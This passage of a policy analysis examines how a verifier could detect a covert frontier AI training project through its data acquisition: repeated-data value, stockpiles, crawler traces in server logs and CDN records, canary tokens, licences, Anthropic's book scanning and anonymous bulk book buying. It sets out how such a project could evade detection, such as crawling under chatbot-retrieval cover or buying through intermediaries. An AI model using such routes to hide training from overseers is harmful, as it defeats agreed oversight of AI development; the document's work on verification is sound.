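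### The cost of repeating text

A project that relies on a fixed stockpile may have to train on the same text many times. Early studies reached different conclusions about how much this harms a model. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating part of the data could make a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the data were nearly as useful as the same amount of new text. Xue and colleagues, also in 2023, found that repetition harmed larger models more.

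Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, explain much of this disagreement. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on between 5 and 300 tokens per parameter, with up to 16 passes over the same text. For every repeated run they also had results from models that had trained once on entirely new text. This let them ask how much new text would have produced an equally good model. They define the value of a repeated token, η, as:

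η = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the total number of tokens trained on, including repeats, and U_eq is the amount of new text that would train a model equally well. If a model trains twice on 1 billion tokens and does as well as one that trained once on 1.9 billion, then η is 0.9.

The second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of new text at every training budget. After that the value fell, and it fell faster for models with fewer tokens per parameter. With eight passes, repeated tokens were worth about 0.65 on average at 300 tokens per parameter and nothing at 5. Their average value dropped to one half at roughly this number of passes:

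R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Whether larger models suffer more from repeated text depends on whether the amount of text grows with the model. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the amount of text along with the model, the best number of passes barely changed. A covert project with a fixed stockpile is in the first situation, so the larger its model, the fewer times it can usefully repeat its text.

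DeepSeek-V4-Pro's figures show what this might mean at the frontier. Its 33 trillion tokens come to about 21 for each of its 1.6 trillion parameters, which gives an R_c of about 5.6. A project could reach the same total with 5.9 trillion distinct tokens, only a little more than the English web text left after the search across all 99 snapshots. The repeated tokens would be worth half as much as new ones, so the run would be equivalent to about 19.5 trillion new tokens:

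5.9 + ½ × (33 − 5.9) ≈ 19.5

That is about as much as Solar Open's developers used. On the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, the 33-trillion-token run takes about eleven days, whereas 19.5 trillion new tokens would take about six and a half. Using the stockpile therefore adds four or five days of training, a modest delay for a project that avoids having to gather anything.

This is an extrapolation from models thousands of times smaller. It is also unclear whether to count all of V4-Pro's parameters or only the 49 billion active ones. Counting only the active ones would raise R_c to about 13, well outside the range that Chai and Xiong tested. They also found that repetition does more harm when badly organised, for example when a model sees the same batch many times in a row. I would trust the estimate only for its main implication, that a few trillion distinct tokens can support a very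 large run, with some loss of quality or extra computing time.

### Could a project train on the raw archive?

A project could also stretch its stockpile by filtering out less of it. The unfiltered public archive is much larger than the filtered corpora. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives the stock of text on the internet as 200 to 500 trillion tokens, a range taken from a 2024 paper by Villalobos and colleagues. DCLM-Pool alone has 240 trillion, although many of those are copies. If models could learn efficiently from unfiltered text, a project that had downloaded DCLM-Pool would have enough bulk text for years.

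Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering is needed. Training on all of DCLM-Pool was far beyond their budget, so they took a random sample of 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions of it. The loosest filter kept about half of the text. A filter modelled on RefinedWeb kept 13%, and the strictest, which reproduced DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%, or about 14 million tokens. They trained models of different sizes on each version until further training stopped helping or they ran out of computing power. Then they compared the best result from each dataset, regardless of how much computing power it took. Their main measure was *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

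The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Mohri and colleagues then tried to make the data worse by adding random strings of letters and documents with their words shuffled. Larger models mostly learned to handle the added text. The 330-million-parameter model even ended up better with most of the shuffled additions than without them, presumably because a shuffled document still shows which words tend to occur together.

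Unfiltered text becomes the better choice only with a great deal of computing power. In a model with a billion parameters, it overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass with a 670-million-token sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. From a series of such crossing points, Mohri and colleagues project that training on all of DCLM-Pool would become the better choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP, 100,000 times the 10²⁵ estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need about 3,200 years to do that much computation.

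So a covert project would still have to filter, and it couldn't count all 240 trillion raw tokens as useful. The experiment's projection also extrapolates from results on at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. The small samples contained few duplicates, while the full archive contains many, and the models had a simpler design than most recent frontier models. The finding that bad text does little lasting harm to a large model is more likely to carry over. A project short of material could loosen its filters somewhat and lose some efficiency.

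### What a stockpile lacks

A model cannot learn from its corpus about events after its developer stopped collecting data. This matters a great deal for an assistant that answers questions about the news, but much less for a model used for programming or mathematics. A finished model can also look up recent facts with a search tool. Some evidence suggests that newer crawls are better training material in general. Hugging Face recommends three of them, from late 2023 to April 2024, for training runs under 550 billion tokens, because it found that snapshots do not all perform equally well. It doesn't explain the difference, which could come from better crawling as easily as from fresher content.

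The public archives also keep growing, so a project that depends on them can update its stockpile every month. However, newer text contains more mass-produced propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, examined a network of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI to publish propaganda in bulk. Common Crawl held 37 of the network's English-language pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are a tiny share of the archive's billions of pages, and a developer can filter out known sites.

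Since 2023, many publishers have barred AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit a site. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's educational pages, came from sites that barred Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025.

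These closures make old stockpiles more valuable, because snapshots that people have already copied still contain the earlier pages. Common Crawl's archive may even contain text that publishers never meant to give away. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found millions of paywalled news articles. Common Crawl called claims in *The Atlantic*'s article false and misleading. Old snapshots lack anything those publishers have written since.

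So far the loss seems to be concentrated in news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets with a record of accurate reporting supplied 0.46% of FineWeb's tokens in 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. Over a similar period, the share of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. A project that wants to teach a model science or programming has little reason to worry about the loss.

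Common Crawl's crawler does not run the scripts that many modern sites use to load their text, so it archives those pages without the text. DFRLab noticed this on a group of Chinese public-relations sites, whose articles were missing from every archived page it checked.

Specialised post-training data is the largest gap. A web archive contains no reinforcement-learning environments built for a model that is still in development, and few records of an agent working through a long task with current software. Existing developers have such material from their earlier models, but unlike bulk text, it becomes less useful as models improve. Once a model reliably solves every task in an environment, it learns very little from more practice there. A project that wants to surpass its predecessors therefore has to keep making or acquiring harder tasks, however much text it started with.

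### Before the agreement and after it

A stockpile changes what a verifier can conclude from finding nothing. The earlier example gave a covert project a 60% chance of heavy web crawling and an innocent company 20%, on the assumption that every covert project needed new text. Suppose instead that some of them already have enough, and that these crawl no more often than innocent companies do. If half have a stockpile, the chance that a covert project crawls falls to 40%:

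0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The table repeats the calculation for different shares, again starting from a belief of 1%.

| Covert projects that already have enough text | Chance that a covert project crawls | Belief if she finds crawling | Belief if she finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| Half | 40% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Nine in ten | 24% | 1.2% | 0.95% |

If the share is nine in ten, looking for crawling is of little use to the verifier, because her estimate of whether a secret project exists would barely change whether or not she found it.

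The share of secret projects that already hold a stockpile of data depends heavily on when they began to prepare. A state or firm that expects a treaty can collect text openly before it takes effect, and negotiations would probably give everyone months or years of notice. A verifier would learn little from a surge in collection during that time, because honest firms would also want to stock up on data before the rules changed.

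After the agreement, a project without a stockpile has to gather its data while somebody may be watching. If it downloads a public corpus, thousands of other people are making the same download. Copying a developer's private corpus would leave a record in that developer's logs, where a transfer of 80 terabytes is harder to explain. An inspector already on site to check the chips could ask to see those logs. They would help only if the developer was the victim of the copying, because a developer running the covert project could have legitimate reasons to transfer files between its own machines every day.

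Finding no crawling also gradually becomes stronger evidence against a covert project as the years pass. A firm with a good corpus on the day of the treaty has little need for new bulk text in the first year. By the fifth, unless the firm had been adding to that corpus, a general model trained on it would know nothing of the previous five years' software, science and events. If the share of covert projects with enough text fell from nine in ten to half over that period, finding no crawling would lower the verifier's belief in a covert project from 1% to 0.8% instead of 0.95%. She would still learn far less than from finding no crawling by a government that had never built a language model and had no company able to supply it with a corpus.

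## What web crawling shows to outsiders

A project that lacks text has to fetch it, and each page it fetches from the live web comes from a *web server*, a computer that someone else runs. The server normally logs each request it answers.

### What a server records

A typical log line gives the visitor's internet address, the date and time, the page requested, a code showing whether the request succeeded, and the number of bytes the server sent. It also includes the *user agent*, the name the visiting software gives itself, such as OpenAI's GPTBot. The address identifies a network, often a cloud provider's, but perhaps only the provider knows which customer was using it. The user agent may be false. In *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, Petrillo and Müller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, warn that anyone can pretend to be "AIbot" and that it is hard to tell one robot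 from another.

The rate and pattern of visits are harder to dispute. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with LogRip* (Hoetzlein, 2025) examines the logs of the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which tests local water quality. Its website received over 150,000 page requests in 20 days, about 7,500 a day, from all over the world. When Hoetzlein plotted the requests by time and address, the bots stood out because they visited at regular intervals, around the clock, or every day including weekends. He estimated that AI crawlers and other bots made 80% to 95% of the requests.

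Hoetzlein's method can detect machines but not their purpose. He acknowledges that a search engine, a database or a company collecting training data could produce the same pattern. He attributed the pattern to AI because few people outside New York State need the state's water data, but this is a better argument against human readers than against search engines.

A server can also collect technical details about a visitor's connection and browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Bouhenniche et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which six AI agents visited test websites. These details distinguished every agent from human visitors and from the other agents. Some operators disguise their crawlers, but in this experiment disguise often made the software easier to detect. The agents operated a browser to carry out a task, so the result may not hold for bulk crawlers.

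The user agent may become more trustworthy. In September 2026, a working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, adopted a proposal called Web Bot Auth. It lets a crawler sign its requests so that websites can verify them with a cryptographic key its operator publishes. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) points out that a signature proves who declared a purpose but not that the declaration is true. A covert project crawling under a cover story could still provide a valid signature. But if nearly all legitimate crawlers signed, an unsigned one that fetched billions of pages would look much more suspicious than it does today.

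### Who can see many sites at once

Some site owners care a great deal about crawlers, including the many news publishers that have barred AI crawlers since 2023. But each owner sees only the visits to their own site, and a crawl of the whole web may take just a few pages from each site.

*Content-delivery networks* have a much wider view. These companies keep copies of customers' web pages on computers around the world and answer visitors on the customers' behalf, so the requests pass through their machines. The best-known is Cloudflare. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, reports that more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites use its network. Cloudflare's staff can notice the same visitor on thousands of unrelated sites.

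Network operators can see how much data moves between crawler and site, and between which addresses, but encryption usually hides the pages themselves. Large cloud companies may see both ends of the traffic, because they host websites and also rent out machines that people use for crawling. Specialised firms also track bots. Kasada sells protection against them, and Dark Visitors keeps a catalogue of them. Like Cloudflare, Kasada profits from concern about crawlers, so it has a reason to look for them and perhaps also to make them sound alarming.

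None of these companies works for a verifier, who would have the same trouble getting their records as she would with Amazon's download logs.

### How big a crawl has to be

Suppose a project wants to fetch 10 billion pages in 30 days, which is about 2.6 million seconds:

10 billion ÷ 2.592 million ≈ 3,900 pages a second

At 40 kilobytes a page, the size assumed earlier for Olmo 3's raw pages, the traffic is:

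3,900 × 40 kilobytes × 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.2 gigabits a second

*Crawling a billion web pages in just over 24 hours, in 2025* (Chan, 2025) describes how one engineer crawled 1.005 billion pages in 25.5 hours for $462, using 12 rented machines. The median page was 138 kilobytes before compression. Servers commonly compress pages before sending them, and Common Crawl's compressed archive averages about 33 kilobytes per page (10 petabytes for 300 billion pages), so 40 kilobytes is a reasonable estimate for a compressed page. If servers sent every page uncompressed, the crawl considered here would need about 4.3 gigabits a second.

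Chan's network readings were higher still, at roughly a megabyte per page. Each second, each machine handled some 950 pages and moved about a gigabyte, counting traffic in both directions. That traffic may include large files and failed requests. Even at a megabyte per page, the 10-billion-page crawl would need only about 32 gigabits a second, and each of his machines had a 25-gigabit connection.

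Cheap large-scale crawling dates back to at least 2012. Nielsen spent just under $580 on 20 rented machines for the crawl described in *How to crawl a quarter billion webpages in 40 hours* (2012). Lee, Leonard and colleagues fetched 6.3 billion pages in 41 days with a single university server (*IRLbot*).

Ten billion pages would not make a frontier corpus, though. When Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3's corpus, 15% of archived pages survived the filters that came before the search for duplicates, and the finished documents averaged about 835 tokens. If a fresh crawl visited every page once and met no duplicates, it would yield about 125 tokens per page:

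0.15 × 835 ≈ 125

The 10 billion pages would then supply 1.25 trillion tokens. An entirely new corpus of 30 trillion tokens, slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, would take 240 billion pages. This estimate is optimistic because different sites often carry the same text. Olmo 3's heavily duplicated archive yielded 32 tokens per page, and at that rate the project would need about 940 billion pages.

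| Crawl | Pages a second | Gigabits a second at 40 kilobytes a page | Machines at Chan's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion pages in 30 days | 3,900 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 240 billion pages in 30 days | 93,000 | 30 | 100 |
| 240 billion pages in a year | 7,600 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 940 billion pages in a year | 30,000 | 9.5 | 33 |

At Chan's prices, fetching 240 billion pages would cost about $110,000 and fetching 940 billion about $430,000, excluding long-term storage. A covert project could afford this, but it might struggle to find that many different pages, since Google's whole search index contains hundreds of billions. It would also have little reason to try when it could copy existing archives, so a realistic covert crawl would be smaller and would add recent or missing text.

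The effect on individual sites depends on how widely the project spreads its requests. Chan took pages only from about a million popular sites, gave his contact details in the user agent, and waited at least 70 seconds between requests to the same site, so no site could have received more than about 1,300 requests. Crawling 10 billion pages in 30 days, spread evenly over a million sites, would mean about 330 requests a day to each site, which few owners would notice. Crawling 240 billion pages would mean 8,000 a day, slightly more than the water-testing institute received from all its visitors.

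### The traffic it would hide in

Several counts put bots at over half of web traffic, though they measure different things. Chowdhury compares two, from the security company Imperva and from Cloudflare. Imperva put bots at 51% of all requests to its customers in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. Cloudflare counted only requests for web pages and put bots at 57.5% in June 2026. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's public data but gives a much lower 35.5% for the third quarter of 2026, presumably because that figure covers a broader set of requests.

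Search Engine Journal reports that AI bots made 4.2% of page requests on Cloudflare's network in 2025, slightly less than Google's main crawler alone. Among crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare has identified, training is now the most common purpose. It accounted for 52% of their requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025, according to Weiss and colleagues. Crawlers that combine purposes such as search and training made over 36%. By September, training's share had fallen to 44%, according to SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026).

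These shares cover only crawlers that Cloudflare could classify, so they probably omit an anonymous crawler run by a covert project. They do show how much innocent crawling would take place alongside it. Wikimedia's sites alone receive about 25 billion page views a month, and Petrillo and Müller attribute 35% of them to bots. Those nearly 9 billion bot views are almost as many as the requests the 10-billion-page crawl would make across the entire web.

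An agreement that banned frontier training might reduce this background traffic, because honest companies would need less training data. Search engines and chatbots would still fetch pages for their users.

### Crawls that outsiders noticed

In October 2024, Fortune reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was running a crawler that collected web pages about 25 times as fast as OpenAI's and 3,000 times as fast as Anthropic's. Kasada supplied the figures and dated the crawler's release to April of that year (Hays, 2024, *TikTok's parent launched a web scraper*). Dark Visitors confirmed that the crawler existed. ByteDance did not answer questions, but someone familiar with the company said it was "clear" that ByteDance was working on a new language model.

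Website owners had seen ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, in their logs since 2018, according to PPC Land. ByteDance built it to index pages for a search engine launched in 2019, and when British news publishers complained in December 2023, the company said the crawler served search. PPC Land concludes that ByteDance probably expanded a search crawler to gather training data in 2023 and 2024. If so, the search explanation had been true for years and may still have been partly true when it became misleading. Outsiders noticed the change because the volume of crawling rose so sharply, but it took an insider to connect the crawling to a particular model.

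Bytespider and a crawler that Meta launched in July 2024 were easy to follow because they used their own names. *A new web crawler launched by Meta last month* (Hays, 2024) reports that three tracking firms had spotted Meta's crawler by 20 August. Declared names can still cause confusion because impostors use them. One database lists 2,501 internet addresses for Bytespider and another 1,492 for impostors.

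Wikimedia's engineers noticed crawling through the cost of serving it. Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) explain in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* that people tend to read the same popular articles, so Wikimedia can send them copies from nearby data centres. Crawlers also read obscure pages, and those requests go to a central data centre, which is more expensive. While moving some of their systems, the engineers saw that only a fraction of this expensive traffic behaved like a web browser. They found that at least 65% of it came from bots, although bots made only about 35% of page views.

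The bandwidth Wikimedia uses to send out images and video had also grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting pictures for AI models. The strain showed when former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024 and many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour.

Mueller and colleagues do not name the companies responsible. Their case also makes text collection look more visible than it would be, because images and video use far more bandwidth than text. Wikimedia offers Wikipedia's text as a bulk download, so a project could get it without adding to the crawler traffic.

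In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, whose AI service answers questions by reading web pages, of evading websites' blocks on crawlers (*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, 2025). Perplexity disputed the accusation. Cloudflare had investigated after some of its customers blocked Perplexity's crawlers and found that it could still get at their content. Its staff set up new websites that no search engine had indexed and that barred all bots, then asked Perplexity about them. The service gave detailed answers about their content. Cloudflare attributed 20 to 25 million requests a day to Perplexity's declared crawler and another 3 to 6 million to an undeclared one, across tens of thousands of sites.

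Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for somebody else's traffic. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs web browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through that service. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling. Montti, who writes about search engines, thought Perplexity made a strong case that Cloudflare was blocking legitimate traffic.

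Cloudflare's test sites are good evidence that Perplexity read pages it had been told not to read. They provide little evidence of who sent the millions of other requests, and the two companies' figures for those differ by a factor of more than sixty. A verifier looking for a secret project would also have to work out who sent the requests, but without the advantages of Perplexity's case, where there was a public product to test and a company with an incentive to reply in detail.

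A covert crawl might be easier to find than Perplexity's because of its volume. Crawling ten billion pages in 30 days takes about 333 million requests a day. If a fifth went to sites on Cloudflare's network, Cloudflare would handle about 67 million a day, at least ten times the undeclared traffic it attributed to Perplexity. Cloudflare could probably detect such a crawl if it were looking. But it began looking at Perplexity only after customers complained, and they had grounds to complain because a public service was using their pages. A covert project with no public product would not give them that evidence.

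### Planted details that identify a crawler

Cloudflare's test showed that Perplexity had read certain pages. A refined version of the test can also show which crawler fetched them. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, created 20 websites about fictional people and companies. Each had ten blanks for details such as a home town or a favourite food, and the server filled them in differently for each visitor. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said Los Angeles, its information had come from the second crawler. These planted details are called *canary tokens*.

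The researchers counted visitors as different if they had different user agents or came from different networks, and recorded 4,042 over the whole study. After two months, they asked 22 chatbots about the sites, telling them to search the internet and then asking whether they had found other versions. They ignored any match that rested on one detail from one site. Each detail came from a pool of at least 1,000 possible values, so the chance of two matching by luck was about one in a million.

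Eighteen of the chatbots returned planted details. The others, DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid, found nothing. The results show how loosely a crawler's name can be connected to the company that ends up with the text:

- Ten of the 18 chatbots returned details that the researchers had shown only to the crawlers of Google, Microsoft's Bing or the search engine Brave. Most of these chatbots belonged to other companies.
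- Six returned details shown to visitors that had identified themselves as ordinary web browsers.
- Twelve kept returning content after the researchers took some sites offline and told all bots to stay away from the rest.

In the most common case, a site owner who checked the log would have seen Google's crawler and could not have known that another company's chatbot was using the page.

A verifier could trace an anonymous crawler to a company with a public chatbot by planting pages for the crawler to collect, then questioning the chatbot to see which details it repeats. This would not reveal a model that the public cannot use, because the verifier could not question it. If inspectors had already found a secret model, they could ask it about pages planted earlier and perhaps learn where its text came from.

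The second obstacle is that the experiment almost certainly measured live retrieval, meaning pages that chatbots looked up while answering. The researchers told the chatbots to search, and two months is very little time for a company to collect text, train a model on it and release the result. One chatbot, Duck.ai, stopped returning the details once the sites went offline or barred bots, which would be hard to explain if the model had learned them in training. Seiden and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their short study and suggest that a longer and larger one might detect training. Even then, planted text would have to survive filters that discard most web pages, and a model might not retain a detail that appeared only once in its training data.

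### Innocent reasons to crawl

Some possible cover stories are easier to check than others. If an organisation says it is building a public archive like Common Crawl's, anyone can check whether the archive exists and whether it grows at the rate the crawling implies. A private archive would be harder to verify, but it would be odd for anyone to want billions of miscellaneous web pages for private use.

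A search engine sends people to the sites it has crawled, and Cloudflare measures how often this happens. By mid-2026, according to Chowdhury, Google's crawlers requested about five pages for every visitor that Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's requested several hundred and Anthropic's between one and five thousand. A company that claimed to run a search engine but sent almost nobody to the sites it crawled would be worth questioning. There might still be an innocent explanation, since a new search engine has few users, and visits from mobile apps often arrive without a record of where they came from, which makes the ratio of pages to visitors look higher than it is.

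A covert project could best explain its crawling as retrieval for a chatbot, especially if the company's declared business is inference. Such retrieval is also common. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that fetches triggered by users' questions grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network over 2025. Tests of several companies' services also found that one question could set off several requests, with a median of six from xAI's software.

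Fetching in response to questions should look different from bulk crawling, since it follows what people ask about and when they are awake. A verifier can't rely on this difference because, as Seiden and colleagues explain, some chatbots also answer from large collections of pages that a company has crawled in advance, and OpenAI builds its own. Such a company has a legitimate reason to crawl billions of pages, including obscure ones, and to keep the text. It could then train a model on that text without making any more requests to websites.

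How much a crawl should raise the verifier's suspicion depends mostly on who is behind it. If 90% of chatbot companies with a covert project crawl heavily, and 80% of those without one do too, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and a heavy crawl would barely raise a suspicion of 1%. A heavy crawl traced to a defence ministry with no search engine, archive or chatbot would be much stronger evidence. If 60% of such ministries with a covert project would crawl heavily, and 1% of those without one, the ratio is 60, and her suspicion rises from 1% to 38%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast should hold for any plausible ones. An organisation like the ministry would therefore gain the most from getting its text another way, such as buying it.

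## What buying data and human expertise leaves on record

While a crawl may leave only an internet address in a log, a purchase involves a seller, a contract describing the data, a payment through a bank, and a delivery. Even if an intermediary signs the contract, somebody has to pay the intermediary and receive the data. Verifiers can also question the seller, which would be worthwhile because Scher and Thiergart expect interviews to be an effective way to check many kinds of claims.

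### Licences for news, forums and images

A licence lets a developer use material that still belongs to someone else. The table lists four well-known deals, with prices from press reports.

| Buyer and seller | Material | Date | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Reddit | Forum posts | February 2024 | About $60 million a year |
| OpenAI and News Corp | News articles | May 2024 | Over $250 million in five years |
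| Microsoft and HarperCollins | Non-fiction books | November 2024 | $5,000 a title for three years |
| Amazon and the New York Times | News articles and recipes | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year |

Image archives sell licences too. Shutterstock, which supplies stock photographs, earned $104 million from AI developers in 2023.

Outsiders learned about some of these deals because the sellers had obligations to investors or authors. Reddit was about to go public, so it told investors that its data licences were worth $203 million in total. HarperCollins needed its authors' consent, and one of them, Daniel Kibblesmith, posted the offer online. The publisher did not name the buyer, but Bloomberg soon reported that it was Microsoft.

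A company can easily explain a news licence without mentioning training. Amazon's deal with the New York Times also lets it show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, so the same contract would suit a company that trained no models.

A covert project would probably not buy such a licence anyway. Developers pay for licences partly to avoid lawsuits over public products, and a hidden model has no public users. Even companies with public products say they cannot license most of what they need. Anthropic (2025), defending itself against a copyright claim, argued there was no evidence that a market could develop for licensing a corpus of billions of works.

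Finding a news licence might therefore make a verifier less suspicious. Suppose 5% of covert projects and 20% of innocent AI developers hold one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, which would lower a 1% probability that a developer is running a covert project to about 0.25%. Buying unpublished material, such as a chemical company's laboratory records, is harder to explain as part of a news or chatbot service. The buyer could still say it was training a small model for chemistry, which the treaty might permit.

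### Anthropic's book programme

Books offer a better test, because Anthropic tried to keep a very large purchase quiet and a lawsuit later brought out the records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books between early 2021 and July 2022. It later grew wary of training on them for legal reasons, and when it stopped, its models took a "performance hit", according to the same court's *Order on Class Certification* (2025). The company then looked for books of similar quality to buy. Its chief executive and its head of training discussed what it would cost to buy every book in LibGen, one of the pirate libraries.

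In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, and asked him to obtain "all the books in the world". He wrote to one or two major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team then emailed distributors and retailers about buying printed books in bulk for a "research library". To avoid buying the same title twice, the purchasers built a database of books the company wanted but did not yet have.

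The filings show that Anthropic bought used books from Better World Books and World of Books, often in batches of tens of thousands. Other companies cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper. In a proposal, one vendor mentioned converting 500,000 to two million books in six months. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books within about a year. The court let Anthropic black out the exact numbers and prices.

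That is a small amount of text for a frontier model. If a book averages 100,000 words, or about 133,000 tokens, then two million books contain:

2 million × 133,000 ≈ 270 billion tokens

This is less than 1% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion. Anthropic wanted the books for their quality, including writing "an editor would approve of". The court noted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, engineers and computing. A covert project could spend more on these instead of acquiring books.

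The programme became public through a lawsuit that was mainly about the pirated copies, which three authors filed in August 2024. The fair-use order of June 2025, issued 16 months after Turvey's arrival, described the buying and scanning and held that both the scanning and the use of books for training were lawful. Many of the supporting documents remained sealed until the court's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), dated 15 January, gave the parties six days to publish whatever it had refused to keep secret. The Washington Post reported on the newly opened files later that month. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes an internal planning document: "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

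The sealing order also shows how much paperwork a purchase creates. The exhibits include a list of a bookseller's available stock, a purchase agreement, a scanning worksheet, an email to a Mexican bookseller and notes of monthly meetings with the finance department. One memo dates from when Anthropic's data team had only four people. Any of these records would have helped a verifier, and booksellers, scanning firms and the company's own accountants all had some of them. But it took a court's power to demand documents to bring them together, and nobody can sue a secret state project in open court.

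Downloading the pirated books also left evidence. Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works that the parties could match to its downloads, under the settlement approved in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

### Book buyers that sellers could not identify

Booksellers noticed many more bulk orders in 2026. In January Ingram, a large American book distributor, warned publishers of a "growing trend" of AI companies buying printed books. It offered to stop knowingly selling a publisher's titles to these companies, but admitted that it might not know what a purchase was for, according to Publishers Weekly (2026).

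*AI's Need for Content Has Put Rare-Book Dealers in a Bind*, a Wall Street Journal article from August 2026, describes second-hand dealers receiving orders for dozens or hundreds of unrelated books from buyers with names such as Red Sparrow Project. The buyers did not haggle and had the books sent to logistics warehouses. They strongly preferred books with an ISBN, the number that identifies each published edition. This preference helped sellers guess that somebody was working through a list for AI training.

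The middlemen often could not or would not say who ended up with the books. Hell Gate's *The AI Book Devourer Is Feasting on New York's Bookstores* reports that the marketplace Alibris told one seller that her orders came from a new client and that it did not know where the books ended up. According to Washington Monthly (2026), the book database ISBNdb advertised a book-buying service for AI companies, with a confidentiality agreement for every customer. 404 Media reported that ISBNdb withdrew the offer after press coverage and called it "a test of market interest".

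A journalist used a $29 tracking device to identify Amazon as the buyer behind one anonymous order for about 1,000 books. The dealer who received the order agreed to hide the device in one of the books. The device travelled through a warehouse in Wisconsin to an Amazon site in Las Vegas, according to GeekWire. 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* reports that Amazon employees there said they cut the bindings off books and scanned them. Amazon said only that it buys books to develop and improve its products.

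In 404 Media's *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training*, a worker recalls hearing that the books were for Kindles, Amazon's e-readers. The worker did not believe it, because Amazon would need publishers' permission to sell the text. GeekWire also considered whether Amazon was scanning for its search-inside-books feature, but publishers supply the files for that. Anyone who knew the trade could see problems with both innocent explanations, but neither the worker nor GeekWire could show what Amazon did with the scans.

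Unusual requests can also be ignored. Pieter de Vries, a Dutch bookseller, received a list of 3,001 titles from a company called 2077AI, which asked him to estimate shipping to China (Sataua 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'*). The email did not mention AI. He and several other Dutch dealers took it for a scam, and he learned of the connection to AI only when a journalist called weeks later.

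A covert project that bought books could claim to be building a digital library. The claim would be believable, because Google has scanned more than 40 million books for its own digital library, and copyright gives the owner a reason to keep the collection closed. A verifier could ask to see the catalogue and who uses the library, but this might not settle the matter, because a real library can also supply training data. Anthropic kept the books in its "research library" permanently, including those it never used for training, and copied selections from the collection into its training data. Bulk book buying would be hard to explain only for an organisation with no library, no publishing business and no declared AI work.

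### Expert work and training environments

Expert data often does not exist until a buyer pays someone to produce it. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write problems and solutions, grade a model's answers, or help build reinforcement-learning environments. Post-training uses all three kinds of work.

The market is large, and a few AI companies account for much of it. In *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Weinberg and Hornstein report that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Press reports put 2024 revenue at more than $1 billion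 for Surge, $870 million for Scale and about $300 million for Turing. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

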